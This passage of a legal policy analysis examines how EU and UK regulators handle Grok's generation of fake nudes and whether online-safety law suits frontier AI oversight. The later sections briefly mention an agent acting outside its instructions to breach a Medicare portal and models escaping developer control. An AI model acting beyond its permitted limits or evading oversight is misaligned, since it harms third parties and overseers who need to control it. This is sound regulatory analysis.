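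The threat of enforcement may be enough to make a company change its product. In April 2024, the Commission told TikTok that it intended to impose interim measures on TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days, and in August the Commission accepted a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The process took 105 days.

Binding commitments let the Commission close a case without deciding whether the company broke the law. If the company breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the case and fine it. The Commission has also used commitments for less urgent problems, such as Meta's tools for reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

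If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, depending on the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of the infringement. It can add daily penalties until the company complies. As a last resort, it can have the Irish regulator ask a court to restrict access to X temporarily, but only for a persistent and serious infringement involving a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

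By 24 July 2026, the European Commission had issued three fines under the DSA, according to its published enforcement record. The table compares them with the Grok case.

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Fine | Time from opening to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: checkmarks, advertising and data access | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million, December 2025 | Almost 24 months |
| Temu | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million, May 2026 | 19 months |
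| AliExpress | March 2024 | June 2025 | €550 million, July 2026 | 28 months |
| X: Grok | January 2026 | None known | None | Still open |

The Temu case may be the closest precedent for the Grok case, because the Commission's preliminary findings criticised Temu's assessment of the risk of illegal products. If the Grok case takes as long as the three that ended in fines, a decision would come between August 2027 and May 2028, and X may have replaced the model several times by then.

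Vergnolle treated the case as undecided on 3 December. She argues that if the Commission cannot get meaningful results over child sexual abuse material, which is the most clearly illegal content, it will struggle with disinformation or addictive design. Her argument is persuasive about the DSA's political credibility, but the images' illegality may not help the Commission much in law, because it still has to prove that X's assessment or precautions were inadequate.

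### X's promises on hate and terror content

A regulator can negotiate an improvement without proving a breach, as Ofcom did in a separate dispute with X. In May 2026, X promised to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terror content in the UK within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. It also promised to consult experts on its reporting system and to block UK access to accounts it determines are run by or for banned terrorist organisations. Ofcom accepted these commitments (Ofcom, 2026), and X agreed to send it performance data every quarter for a year. Ofcom confirmed that the commitments were separate from the Grok investigation (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*).

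X met the speed targets in its first report. But Ofcom doubted that X's tools removed the content effectively, and the same material seemed to be reappearing, according to Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*. Accounts of how well X was working with experts were mixed, and Ofcom planned to check the company's figures with its own tests.

The targets measure how fast X reviews a report, not whether it makes the right decision. They also allow some very slow reviews. If X handled 90% of reports in 10 hours and the remaining 10% in 150 hours, the average would be 24 hours and X would meet both targets. A similar agreement about Grok would need to cover Grok's failure rate on prompts that X had not seen, as well as the speed of removal. The OSA appears to have no equivalent of the DSA's binding commitments, so if X broke a promise, Ofcom would still have to prove that X had breached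 a duty.

### What changed Grok

When X restricted Grok in January, no regulator had made a finding against the company over the tool, so a penalty cannot explain the change. A quiet inquiry does not seem to have been enough either, because the Commission had been asking questions about Grok since September 2025 and X still let users digitally undress people in December.

Publicity helped, but it may have made things worse at first, especially after Musk joined in with his own bikini picture. French prosecutors suspect that he encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. If X was gaining users or attention from the scandal, bad press alone gave it little reason to stop.

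Within about ten days, Ofcom and the Commission had taken action, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. California also began an inquiry. CMS attributed X's response to the mounting pressure from several regulators. X had limited image generation to paying subscribers before either country blocked Grok, so the blocks cannot explain that first step, but they may well have contributed to the stronger restrictions of 14 January.

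X blocked some images only where they were illegal, which suggests that it was responding to the law and not just to public disgust. It applied its limit on editing photographs through the public Grok account to everyone, which fits either explanation. The restrictions most likely resulted from public outrage combined with several governments threatening or taking action at once, but the evidence does not show which mattered most.

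Lawsuits probably mattered less in January, although fear of them may have contributed. Vergnolle cites a lawsuit, reported by The Guardian in September, that accuses xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material. Private claims may have more influence on later versions of Grok, because damages would make weak safeguards more expensive.

Ofcom's influence is much clearer in smaller, later changes, such as the repair of X's age checks. Punto Informatico reports that the Grok app now stops people with UK internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornography. Ofcom had been considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks, so it may have prompted this change too. Users can get around the block with a VPN, which makes their connection appear to come from another country.

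### The charge of censorship

X's supporters regard the Grok investigation as part of a campaign against free speech. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee called the Commission's actions "a pretext", according to Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026). Price (2026) sets out the argument in detail in testimony to that committee, *Can’t Run; Can’t Hide*. Price is a lawyer at ADF International, a conservative Christian legal organisation that supports X's challenge to its DSA fine.

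The strongest form of the argument is that companies will remove lawful speech even if nobody in Brussels orders them to. A company faces a very large fine if it does too little about a vaguely defined systemic risk, such as harm to civic debate, but much less danger if it removes too much lawful speech, so it will remove jokes and political criticism to be safe. An investigation has no legal deadline, and the Commission says its length depends partly on how far the company cooperates. A company might therefore change its rules just to end the investigation, without any court deciding whether the original rules were lawful.

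The incentive is real, and the DSA only partly corrects it by requiring companies to consider fundamental rights when they choose their safeguards. The evidence that the Commission is punishing X for its politics is weaker. The December 2025 fine concerned X's paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, and none of these issues required X to delete a post. The Commission has since imposed larger fines on Temu and AliExpress, two Chinese-owned shopping sites that are not forums for political dissent.

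Grok's images of children and fake nudes are also a poor example of suppressed debate. The objection would have more force if the Commission made X block every unflattering edit of a politician, because that would restrict satire, even if some of the edits were sexist. The Commission can reduce this danger by stating exactly which images its case concerns and requiring safeguards only against those.

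### The dispute over foreign reach

The US government objects that European regulators are governing American companies. In September 2026, the Justice Department applied to support X's case in the EU's General Court to annul the €120 million fine. Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general, said the Commission was trying to reach companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to pass laws protecting its citizens and plenty of evidence to defend the fine in court.

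X clearly operates in the EU, where it reports about 115 million monthly users and has an Irish company that runs the service. Shumate's objection makes more sense for X's American owners. X, Musk and X.AI Holdings all appealed in February, as Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reported. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises the case brought by X.AI Holdings, a Nevada company. The company argues that the Commission never properly notified it that X had been designated, wrongly treated a group of related companies and Musk as one provider, and fined it for a period before it existed. The last complaint is serious if it is accurate.

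X.AI Holdings' appeal does not challenge the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, so even a complete victory would not decide the Grok case. A victory could limit which companies the Commission can fine and whose turnover it can count. The Irish company would still have its own duties as the provider of X.

Price also argues that one country's rules can spread worldwide. Large platforms often prefer a single global policy, so they might apply Germany's law on insulting politicians to a joke between two Americans. Ofcom answers this kind of objection by saying that platforms can protect people in the UK without hiding the content from users elsewhere. X's restrictions support both sides. X was able to limit some images by country, but it changed the public account's editing rules worldwide.

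Ofcom also maintains that being based overseas does not exempt a company with UK users. Katten's *Lessons learnt from Ofcom’s first enforcement of the Online Safety Act* describes a decision in which Ofcom told 4chan this. The position is reasonable for rules that protect people in Britain, but it is harder to defend when a remedy changes the model itself, because a British law may then change the answers Grok gives an American user. A filter that applies only to UK users avoids most of this problem, though it does little to protect a British woman if someone abroad can still use Grok to undress her in a photo.

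## Other laws that reach the model itself

Ofcom and the Commission can act on Grok under the OSA and the DSA mainly because X put it on a social network. Several other laws bind a developer directly because of what its model can do, the data it used or the kind of tool it made. They can apply before anyone has posted a picture, and some apply before the public can use the model.

### The EU AI Act's duties on developers

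The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which in this Act means risk from the capabilities of the most advanced models rather than from a service, as in the DSA. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will.

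Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), and document the results;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

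These developers must therefore red-team their models, which neither the OSA nor the DSA requires. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the duties. It names four risks that developers must always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider risks to fundamental rights, which could include fake nudes, but the code focuses mainly on the first four.

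The AI Office, a part of the Commission, enforces this chapter. It can demand a developer's documents under Article 91. If they are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. For example, if a developer reported that its model refused 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon, the AI Office could check this with its own requests. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

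The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has had powers to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. By early December 2026, the AI Office did not appear to have announced a fine or an evaluation of its own under these powers, so nobody outside it knows how thorough an evaluation would be.

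### When the model is inside a very large service

Grok on X could come under both the AI Act and the DSA, an overlap covered by recital 118 of the AI Act. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law that help courts interpret its articles but do not override them. Under recital 118, a model embedded in a very large platform or search engine is subject to the DSA's risk-management rules, so its developer is presumed to have fulfilled the AI Act's "corresponding obligations" unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

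The presumption spares a company from assessing the same risk twice. However, the DSA has no real counterpart to the duty to protect a model from theft, so xAI would still have to meet that duty. The recital also concerns the model as part of the platform, and should not excuse the developer from assessing the risks of selling the same model to other businesses.

X's missing assessment raises another problem because, on a literal reading, the presumption requires the model to be subject to the DSA's framework but doesn't require the platform to have complied with it. xAI could therefore have claimed the presumption even if X had left Grok out of its DSA reports. A court would probably reject that argument, since the recital assumes that somebody has assessed the risk.

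The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. Its Recital 32 makes the DSA's risk assessments, safeguards and audits "the first point of entry" for assessing AI systems in very large services. The AI Office keeps its power to investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, so the recital is closer to setting the order of review than to granting an exemption. The recital also covers AI systems that are themselves very large services, as ChatGPT now is.

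The amendments gave the AI Office sole responsibility for enforcing the AI Act against the providers of AI systems in these services. It can inspect their premises in the EU, order access to their systems, make them keep data, and accept binding commitments from them. However, under recital 32, officials can use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the DSA, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. If the Commission found a safety test with damaging results in its DSA case on Grok, the AI Office might have to request the test again.

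### The EU ban on nudification tools

The same amendments added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt. It applies to AI systems, meaning finished products, so a developer can still train a model capable of making such images.

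Despite its nickname, the ban covers more than dedicated "nudifier" apps. A company may not release a system if producing this material is its intended purpose. It also may not release a general-purpose image generator if two things are true:

1. The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significantly modifying the system.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

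The second route resembles a duty of care, because one bad image does not prove a breach. A prompt that worked only once would probably not count as "reproducible". The legislators suggested safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs, but they did not set an acceptable failure rate. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital sets a weaker standard, accepting those that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

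Much of what Grok produced last winter would fall outside the ban. For adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the recitals exclude partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts. It would allow an edit that put a woman in an ordinary bikini, however humiliating she found it, but probably not one that put her in transparent clothes. In its DSA case, the Commission does not face this limit and can consider the effects of the bikini pictures on dignity and gender-based violence.

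The ban also forbids deployers from using a system to make this material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague for his own amusement falls under national criminal law instead. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with a maximum of 6% under the DSA.

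### California and New York

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. They must publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

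Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect their model weights. They must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so SB 53 can cover a model that no customer has used.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must cause this harm in one of several ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Grok's fake nudes fall well outside this definition. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't give officials the power to test a model.

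Since its amendment in 2026, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has closely followed SB 53. It applies to large frontier developers, requires them to publish their safety frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### The UK's data protection investigation

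The Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, is investigating X and xAI over Grok. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists this as one of four formal investigations connected with AI-generated sexualised images. The others are by Ofcom, the European Commission and Ireland's data protection regulator.

Data protection law applies whenever an organisation uses information about an identifiable person, including a photograph. It covers Grok's training if xAI used people's posts or pictures, and its deployment when someone uploads a photograph for editing. The Commissioner is examining whether the companies used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built safeguards into Grok's design. A company must carry out an impact assessment before any high-risk use of data, which could mean before training.

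This law applies even if nobody else sees the image. The Commissioner can therefore examine pictures from the standalone Grok app that Ofcom said it could not investigate. The Commissioner can also demand documents, inspect equipment and premises, and order a company to change or stop its use of data. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the law protects people through their data, so it is little help against a model that gives out bomb-making instructions or sexual images of people who do not exist. The Commissioner does not appear to have announced any findings by early December 2026.

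### British offences for image generators

Section 99 of the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 made it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for creating fake intimate images. The offence came into force on 29 June and carries up to three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the developer had made or supplied the tool for that purpose, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the developer intended it. The developer has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making images without consent.

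An app that advertises itself as a way to undress women easily fails this test. A general-purpose chatbot is a harder case, because most people would not think its developer supplied it for that use. The government seems to have expected the offence to cover mainly dedicated tools. On 14 April the minister Sarah Jones told the House of Commons that chatbots "such as Grok" would come under section 216A, the new power to extend the OSA, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). A developer that kept selling an image editor after learning that people mostly used it to undress women would run a much greater risk of prosecution.

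English law defines an intimate image more broadly than the EU ban does. It includes pictures of people wearing only underwear, so some of Grok's edits could meet the English definition but not the EU one.

Section 72 of the UK Parliament's Act creates a separate offence for tools made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence covers possession, and a "thing" can be a program or "information in electronic form". Somebody who kept a model file they knew had been adapted for this purpose could commit the offence without running it. An ordinary image model with weak filters would probably not count, because nobody made or adapted it for that use. The official text still marked section 72 as not in force.

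Companies as well as individuals can commit these crimes. Since 29 June, section 250 of the UK Parliament's Act has made an organisation guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority, with an exception for some conduct entirely outside the UK. Foreign developers are still hard to prosecute. The nudification offence expressly covers acts abroad by British nationals and British companies, so a case against an American company would probably depend on proving that it supplied the tool in England or Wales.

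### Is it a crime to supply an unsafe chatbot?

Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act contains the power to amend the OSA, and section 249 contains a duty to report progress, but the Act contains no chatbot offence. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* and Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* wrongly told the firms' clients that the Act made it an offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content. Both list this as one of two ways in which the Act deals with chatbots. RPC was also wrong to describe the offence in June as a proposal still before Parliament.

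The confusion probably comes from the offence in Baroness Kidron's amendments, which the House of Lords voted for in March. It would have covered chatbots that produced terrorist content, for example, and a wider range of harm if the user was a child. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison. One amendment would also have made it a crime to supply a chatbot without a proper risk assessment, according to its explanatory note in Parallel Parliament's record.

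The House of Commons rejected the amendments, and the government offered the progress report instead. Kidron called this "process not action" and on 16 April asked the Lords to insist on the offence, according to Parallel Parliament. The minister, Hanson, argued that regulation under the OSA would be more effective and enforceable, and the government won by 121 votes to 115. The offence would have given the UK something close to a model-level law, since a developer would have had to assess its chatbot before release whether or not users could share the answers.

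### The laws compared

The table sets these laws beside the OSA and the DSA as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Who has the duty | When it starts | Which harms count | What officials can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSA | Providers of user-to-user and search services; pornography providers for age checks | Before a significant change to a service | Illegal content and offences; content harmful to children | Documents, live systems, tests and UK premises |
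| DSA, strictest duties | Very large platforms and search engines | Yearly, and before a feature with a critical impact | Four groups of systemic risk, including some legal content | Documents, databases, algorithms and premises |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Notification can be due during training | Large-scale harm from advanced capabilities | Documents, and the model itself, including source code |
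| AI Act, nudification ban | Providers of AI systems; professional users | On release, since 2 December 2026 | Non-consensual intimate images; child sexual abuse material | For Grok on X: documents, the AI system and EU premises |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | From training for some duties; a report by release | Catastrophic risks | Published documents and reports to the state; no special power to test models |
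| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Mainly published documents and incident reports |
| UK data protection law | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Before they use the data, including for training | Unlawful or unfair use of personal data | Documents, equipment and premises |
| UK nudification offence | Anyone who makes or supplies a tool for this use | On making, adapting, supplying or offering it | Fake intimate images | Evidence available through ordinary police powers |
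| UK child abuse image-generator offence | Anyone who makes, possesses or supplies such a tool | Not yet in force | Child sexual abuse images | Evidence available through ordinary police powers |

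## Whether online-safety enforcement suits frontier model oversight

Ofcom and the Commission already have investigators, broad powers to demand evidence and open cases about AI. Many of the laws aimed at developers are new, and the American ones rely mostly on companies' own reports. It is therefore tempting to use online-safety law to oversee frontier models as well. Whether this would work depends on which dangers the oversight is meant to address, and three matter most:

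- A model helps somebody carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon.
- An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software itself, acts outside its instructions.
- A developer uses a dangerous model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

British officials have raised versions of all three. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says the head of MI5 has described rogue actors' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. He read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, and Byrne published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). AISI believed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could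 advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

The argument for using online-safety law against these dangers has five premises:

1. The harms that matter reach people as outputs of a service.
2. The law can define these harms as illegal or harmful content or conduct.
3. The duty falls on a company that can change the model.
4. The regulator can obtain the evidence and understand it.
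5. The regulator can act early enough.

If any premise fails for a particular danger, another law has to address that danger. *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction*, an article on the legal affairs site Just Security, comes close to making the argument. It predicts that much effective AI regulation will come from applying existing laws to new capabilities, but it also calls for regulators to "govern capabilities at the model level", which online-safety law does only indirectly.

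### Harm through a service

Most people use a frontier model through a company's app. The company can refuse a request, record it and ban the account, whether the user asks for a fake nude or a recipe for nerve gas. The Open University's *Under the spotlight*, a commentary on the Grok scandal, stresses that AI systems "do not independently decide to generate abusive imagery", because people, mostly men, type the prompts. If harm starts with a user's prompt, it makes sense to regulate the service between the user and the model.

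This was true of Grok's images but is less true of agents. Someone can give an agent a broad goal and leave it to choose the steps, which might include logging into a website or running code on another organisation's computer. The victim may never have used the service. Some models can also be used without any service, because developers release the weights and anyone can run a copy at home. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that such models, many of them Chinese, are easy to adopt and difficult to control after release.

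Lawmakers and regulators can respond by widening the definition of a service. In November 2025, Ofcom admitted that chatbots such as ChatGPT were in a grey area, according to MLex's *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*. Parliament has since given ministers the power to regulate any internet service that can generate AI content, and a commercial agent would probably be covered. The EU has moved faster. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) predicted that most generative AI products would escape the DSA's strictest duties because they typically don't spread information publicly. The Commission avoided this problem for ChatGPT by designating it as a search engine.

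Even a wider definition would apply only where there is a service. The first premise therefore holds for people who misuse a popular chatbot, and could hold for many commercial agents if the law changed. It does not hold for downloaded models or for models that a developer keeps to itself.

### Defining the harm

Just Security attributes regulators' quick response to Grok to an existing consensus that child sexual abuse material is harmful and that consent matters for intimate images. Regulators could therefore apply old prohibitions to AI-generated images. The article suggests that the next case could involve models that write malware, impersonate particular people, produce targeted disinformation or explain how to make dangerous substances.

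Malware is a harder case than fake nudes. Suppose two people give a chatbot the same program and ask it to find security flaws. One maintains the program and wants to fix it, and the other wants to break into a hospital that uses it. The best answer for both is the same list of flaws. A company can block every request for a fake nude of a real person without losing much of value, but if it blocks every request to find security flaws, it also blocks the people trying to fix them.

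Just Security replies that legitimate uses are a poor defence when the harmful use is foreseeable and severe, and proportionate controls could reduce it. That is reasonable, but somebody has to decide which controls are proportionate, for example by choosing between a filter that stops 90% of attackers and 30% of defenders and one that stops 60% and 5%. Online-safety law does not specify which is better. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, the first being that it does not define acceptable harms or risk thresholds.

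Some harms arise only across many outputs. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026), a study of the law on companion chatbots, describes risks such as dependency and the gradual displacement of human relationships. These emerge from billions of ordinary conversations, most of which would look harmless to a moderator. Losing control of an agent is similar, because each of its steps could look routine.

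A broad duty of care might cover harms that nobody has listed. Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible when the government wrote its 2019 White Paper, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November 2026 that a list of dos and don'ts for platforms goes out of date almost as soon as it is written (uncorrected transcript). Fraser and colleagues want a "general, open-ended duty of care" for companies that provide companion chatbots.

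The OSA is narrower than that, since its duties to adults mostly concern criminal offences. Lorna Woods told the same committee that Ofcom's codes had concentrated on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as takedown systems and age checks, although she had expected the regulator to go further without explicit instructions. A better law could satisfy the second premise for many frontier risks, but it would have to name at least the most important of them, because Ofcom's record suggests a regulator will be cautious about the rest.

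### Who can change the model

The third premise is the strongest for the companies that matter most. OpenAI develops and runs ChatGPT, and X's parent company makes Grok. If a regulator requires either service to behave more safely, the same corporate group can retrain the model, change its instructions or withdraw it.

Many other services rent their model from another company. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by MPs and members of the Lords, criticises large developers' freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. These businesses often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee thinks responsibility should fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

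A small company that offers a tutoring chatbot built on another company's model can write better instructions, add a filter and limit the length of conversations, but it can't find out what was in the training data or remove a dangerous ability from the model. If a regulator fined the tutoring company for a weakness in the model, the model's developer might not notice.

The duty could still influence the developer through its customers. A business that faces a fine for unsafe outputs has a reason to ask for test results and to switch to a safer supplier. This pressure will be weak if there are only a few suppliers and they all refuse to accept liability. Putting duties on both companies would be more direct. *AI chatbots and human rights*, an article in the Australian law journal LSJ, proposes an AI-specific duty of care for developers and deployers, covering everything from design to everyday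 operation.

This objection matters less for frontier risks than for ordinary consumer harms. The newest and most capable models usually appear in their developers' own products, so the company with the duty can normally change the model. Ordinary consumer harms can come from thousands of small services.

### Evidence and the skill to understand it

Iqbal Mohamed, an MP, argued in a debate in December 2025 that enforcement works for services provided by people because their processes can be audited, and that no equivalent mechanism exists for AI tools (Parallel Parliament, 2025). This overstates the gap in the law, since Ofcom can demand a chatbot's logs and make a company test the chatbot. His concern is more convincing if it is about expertise.

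Online-safety regulators have had little reason to employ the specialists needed to test frontier models for some dangerous capabilities. Testing whether an image editor will undress people takes some photographs, the subjects' consent and a clear rule for judging the results. Testing whether a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus is much harder, because it takes biologists, secure premises and a judgement about how much the model adds to what a textbook already contains. A realistic cyber test needs a mock network and skilled hackers.

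AISI does employ them, but it has no power to make a company cooperate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act if AISI disagrees with the company's own assessment. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Companies can have good reasons to redact, such as security, but an evaluator that relies on voluntary cooperation cannot require disclosure.

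In the UK, Ofcom therefore has the legal powers, while much of the expertise is at AISI. Ofcom could try to borrow AISI's staff, perhaps by using them as outside experts in an investigation, but it can demand information only for its own online-safety functions. For example, it could ask for a chatbot's results on fraud or child abuse images, but could not demand a full biological weapons evaluation just because AISI wanted one.

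### Acting in time

Online-safety regulators can move fast when the harm is obvious. Ofcom contacted X within days of the first widespread reports about Grok. Both the OSA and the DSA also require companies to assess some new features before launch, so in principle regulators can act before anyone is harmed. The Commission has sometimes asked questions early too. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) notes that in March 2024 the Commission included Google in a request for information about the risks of generative AI to elections.

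Critics say that Ofcom, the British regulator, had plenty of warning and did too little in response. In April 2025, eight months before the scandal, the head of the Molly Rose Foundation called Ofcom's response to the dangers of chatbots "muddled and confused", according to The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025). He also thought that technology companies were rushing out too many chatbots to compete for market share. *Grok, guardrails, and the cost of 'move fast' AI*, by the child protection organisation ICMEC Australia, argues that companies should have to anticipate misuse and not merely respond to it.

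Supporters of the OSA mostly fault its enforcement. Wright told the Lords committee that "the Act allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Damian Collins, who chaired Parliament's scrutiny of the draft law, said Ofcom had denied in written evidence that platforms were obliged to look for illegal content proactively. He reads the section 10 duty to prevent access to such content as requiring them to do so. If he is right, a bolder regulator could demand safeguards that stop a model from generating illegal images.

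Even a bolder Ofcom would lack two things that frontier oversight needs: a duty on companies to send it their risk assessments without being asked, and the power to delay a launch until it has read them. Late action against fake nudes is still useful because it protects the people whom users would have targeted next month. The fifth premise is weakest for the harms that make frontier models different, because late action is nearly useless once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights or somebody has released a virus.

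### The calls for safety tests before release

British MPs pressed for earlier tests in autumn 2026. In September, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed questions it might put to the four companies. One was whether the law should require safety tests before release, or let companies decide for themselves whether a model is powerful enough to need independent testing. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the session on 13 October, when MPs heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then from representatives of the four developers.

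In its conclusions of 18 November, the committee lists ten gaps, including the absence of safety evidence before release and the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models or to restrict or stop a deployment. Its recommendations concern frontier models, so they would cover the most capable chatbots but not necessarily a small companion app. The committee also insists that a government accountable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable.

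Burnham responded on 30 November with four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and a focus on AI for good. He said independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and might even work inside the companies. He also said he had spoken to leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some in the industry had told the government that intervention was needed. His principles do not yet legally require anyone to test anything. In September his AI minister, Narayan (2026), had written only that the government was examining how existing institutions should respond and keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

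Civil-society groups wanted stronger duties for chatbots before the committee began its inquiry. In an opinion article for LBC, the Online Safety Act Network, which campaigns on how the Act works, joined 43 other organisations in backing a House of Lords amendment. They argued that companies that fail to assess and reduce a chatbot's risks should be responsible for endangering its users.

A law on testing before release would have to specify what to test. Testing the finished chatbot, with every filter on, shows what ordinary users are likely to receive. Testing the model without its filters shows what someone could get by bypassing the filters, stealing the weights or working for the developer. The first test suits an online-safety regulator and the second suits AISI. A company could pass the first and fail the second, which might be acceptable for a well-guarded service but alarming if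 the company planned to publish the weights.

The law would also need a rule for model updates, and it could not stop a release in other countries. Firms in the United States and China make most of the leading models, so the UK could threaten them only with the loss of British customers. That threat could persuade a company selling subscriptions, but not an overseas developer that gives its model away.

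Ministers have a new power to amend the Online Safety Act, which they could use to require chatbot companies to assess risks of illegal content before launch. But the power is limited to illegal content and priority offences, so it would be a poor basis for a general system of approving frontier models.

### Five cases

The table applies the premises to five cases, based mainly on the OSA and the DSA as they stand. The last column shows whether the regulator could act before serious harm occurred.

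| Case | 1. Output of a service | 2. Definable harm | 3. Company can change the model | 4. Evidence | 5. Early enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's public image editing | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | No, but later action reduced further harm |
| A companion chatbot that encourages self-harm | Yes | Partly | Sometimes | Partly | Not so far |
| A chatbot that helps with a cyberattack | Yes | Partly | Usually | Partly | Unlikely |
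| The agent that breached the Medicare portal | No | Partly | Yes | Only once someone reports the breach | No |
| A model used only inside its developer | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |

Grok's public image editing fits the argument best. The pictures appeared on a regulated platform, many of them probably broke existing laws, and the group that owned the platform could change the model. But the first regulator to ask questions did not prevent the scandal, and neither case has yet produced a finding. So even this example supports four of the argument's premises fairly well and the fifth only in part.

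Companion chatbots are a harder case because much of the danger lies in the relationship. Fraser and colleagues list several deaths that followed intense conversations with chatbots, including that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had a long romantic exchange with a character on Character.AI. They caution that these cases do not establish that chatbots generally cause such outcomes, but think the cases show plausible ways serious harm can happen. A message urging a child to kill himself is easy to recognise as harmful, but it is much less clear how the law should treat six months of affectionate messages that leave him unwilling to talk to anyone else.

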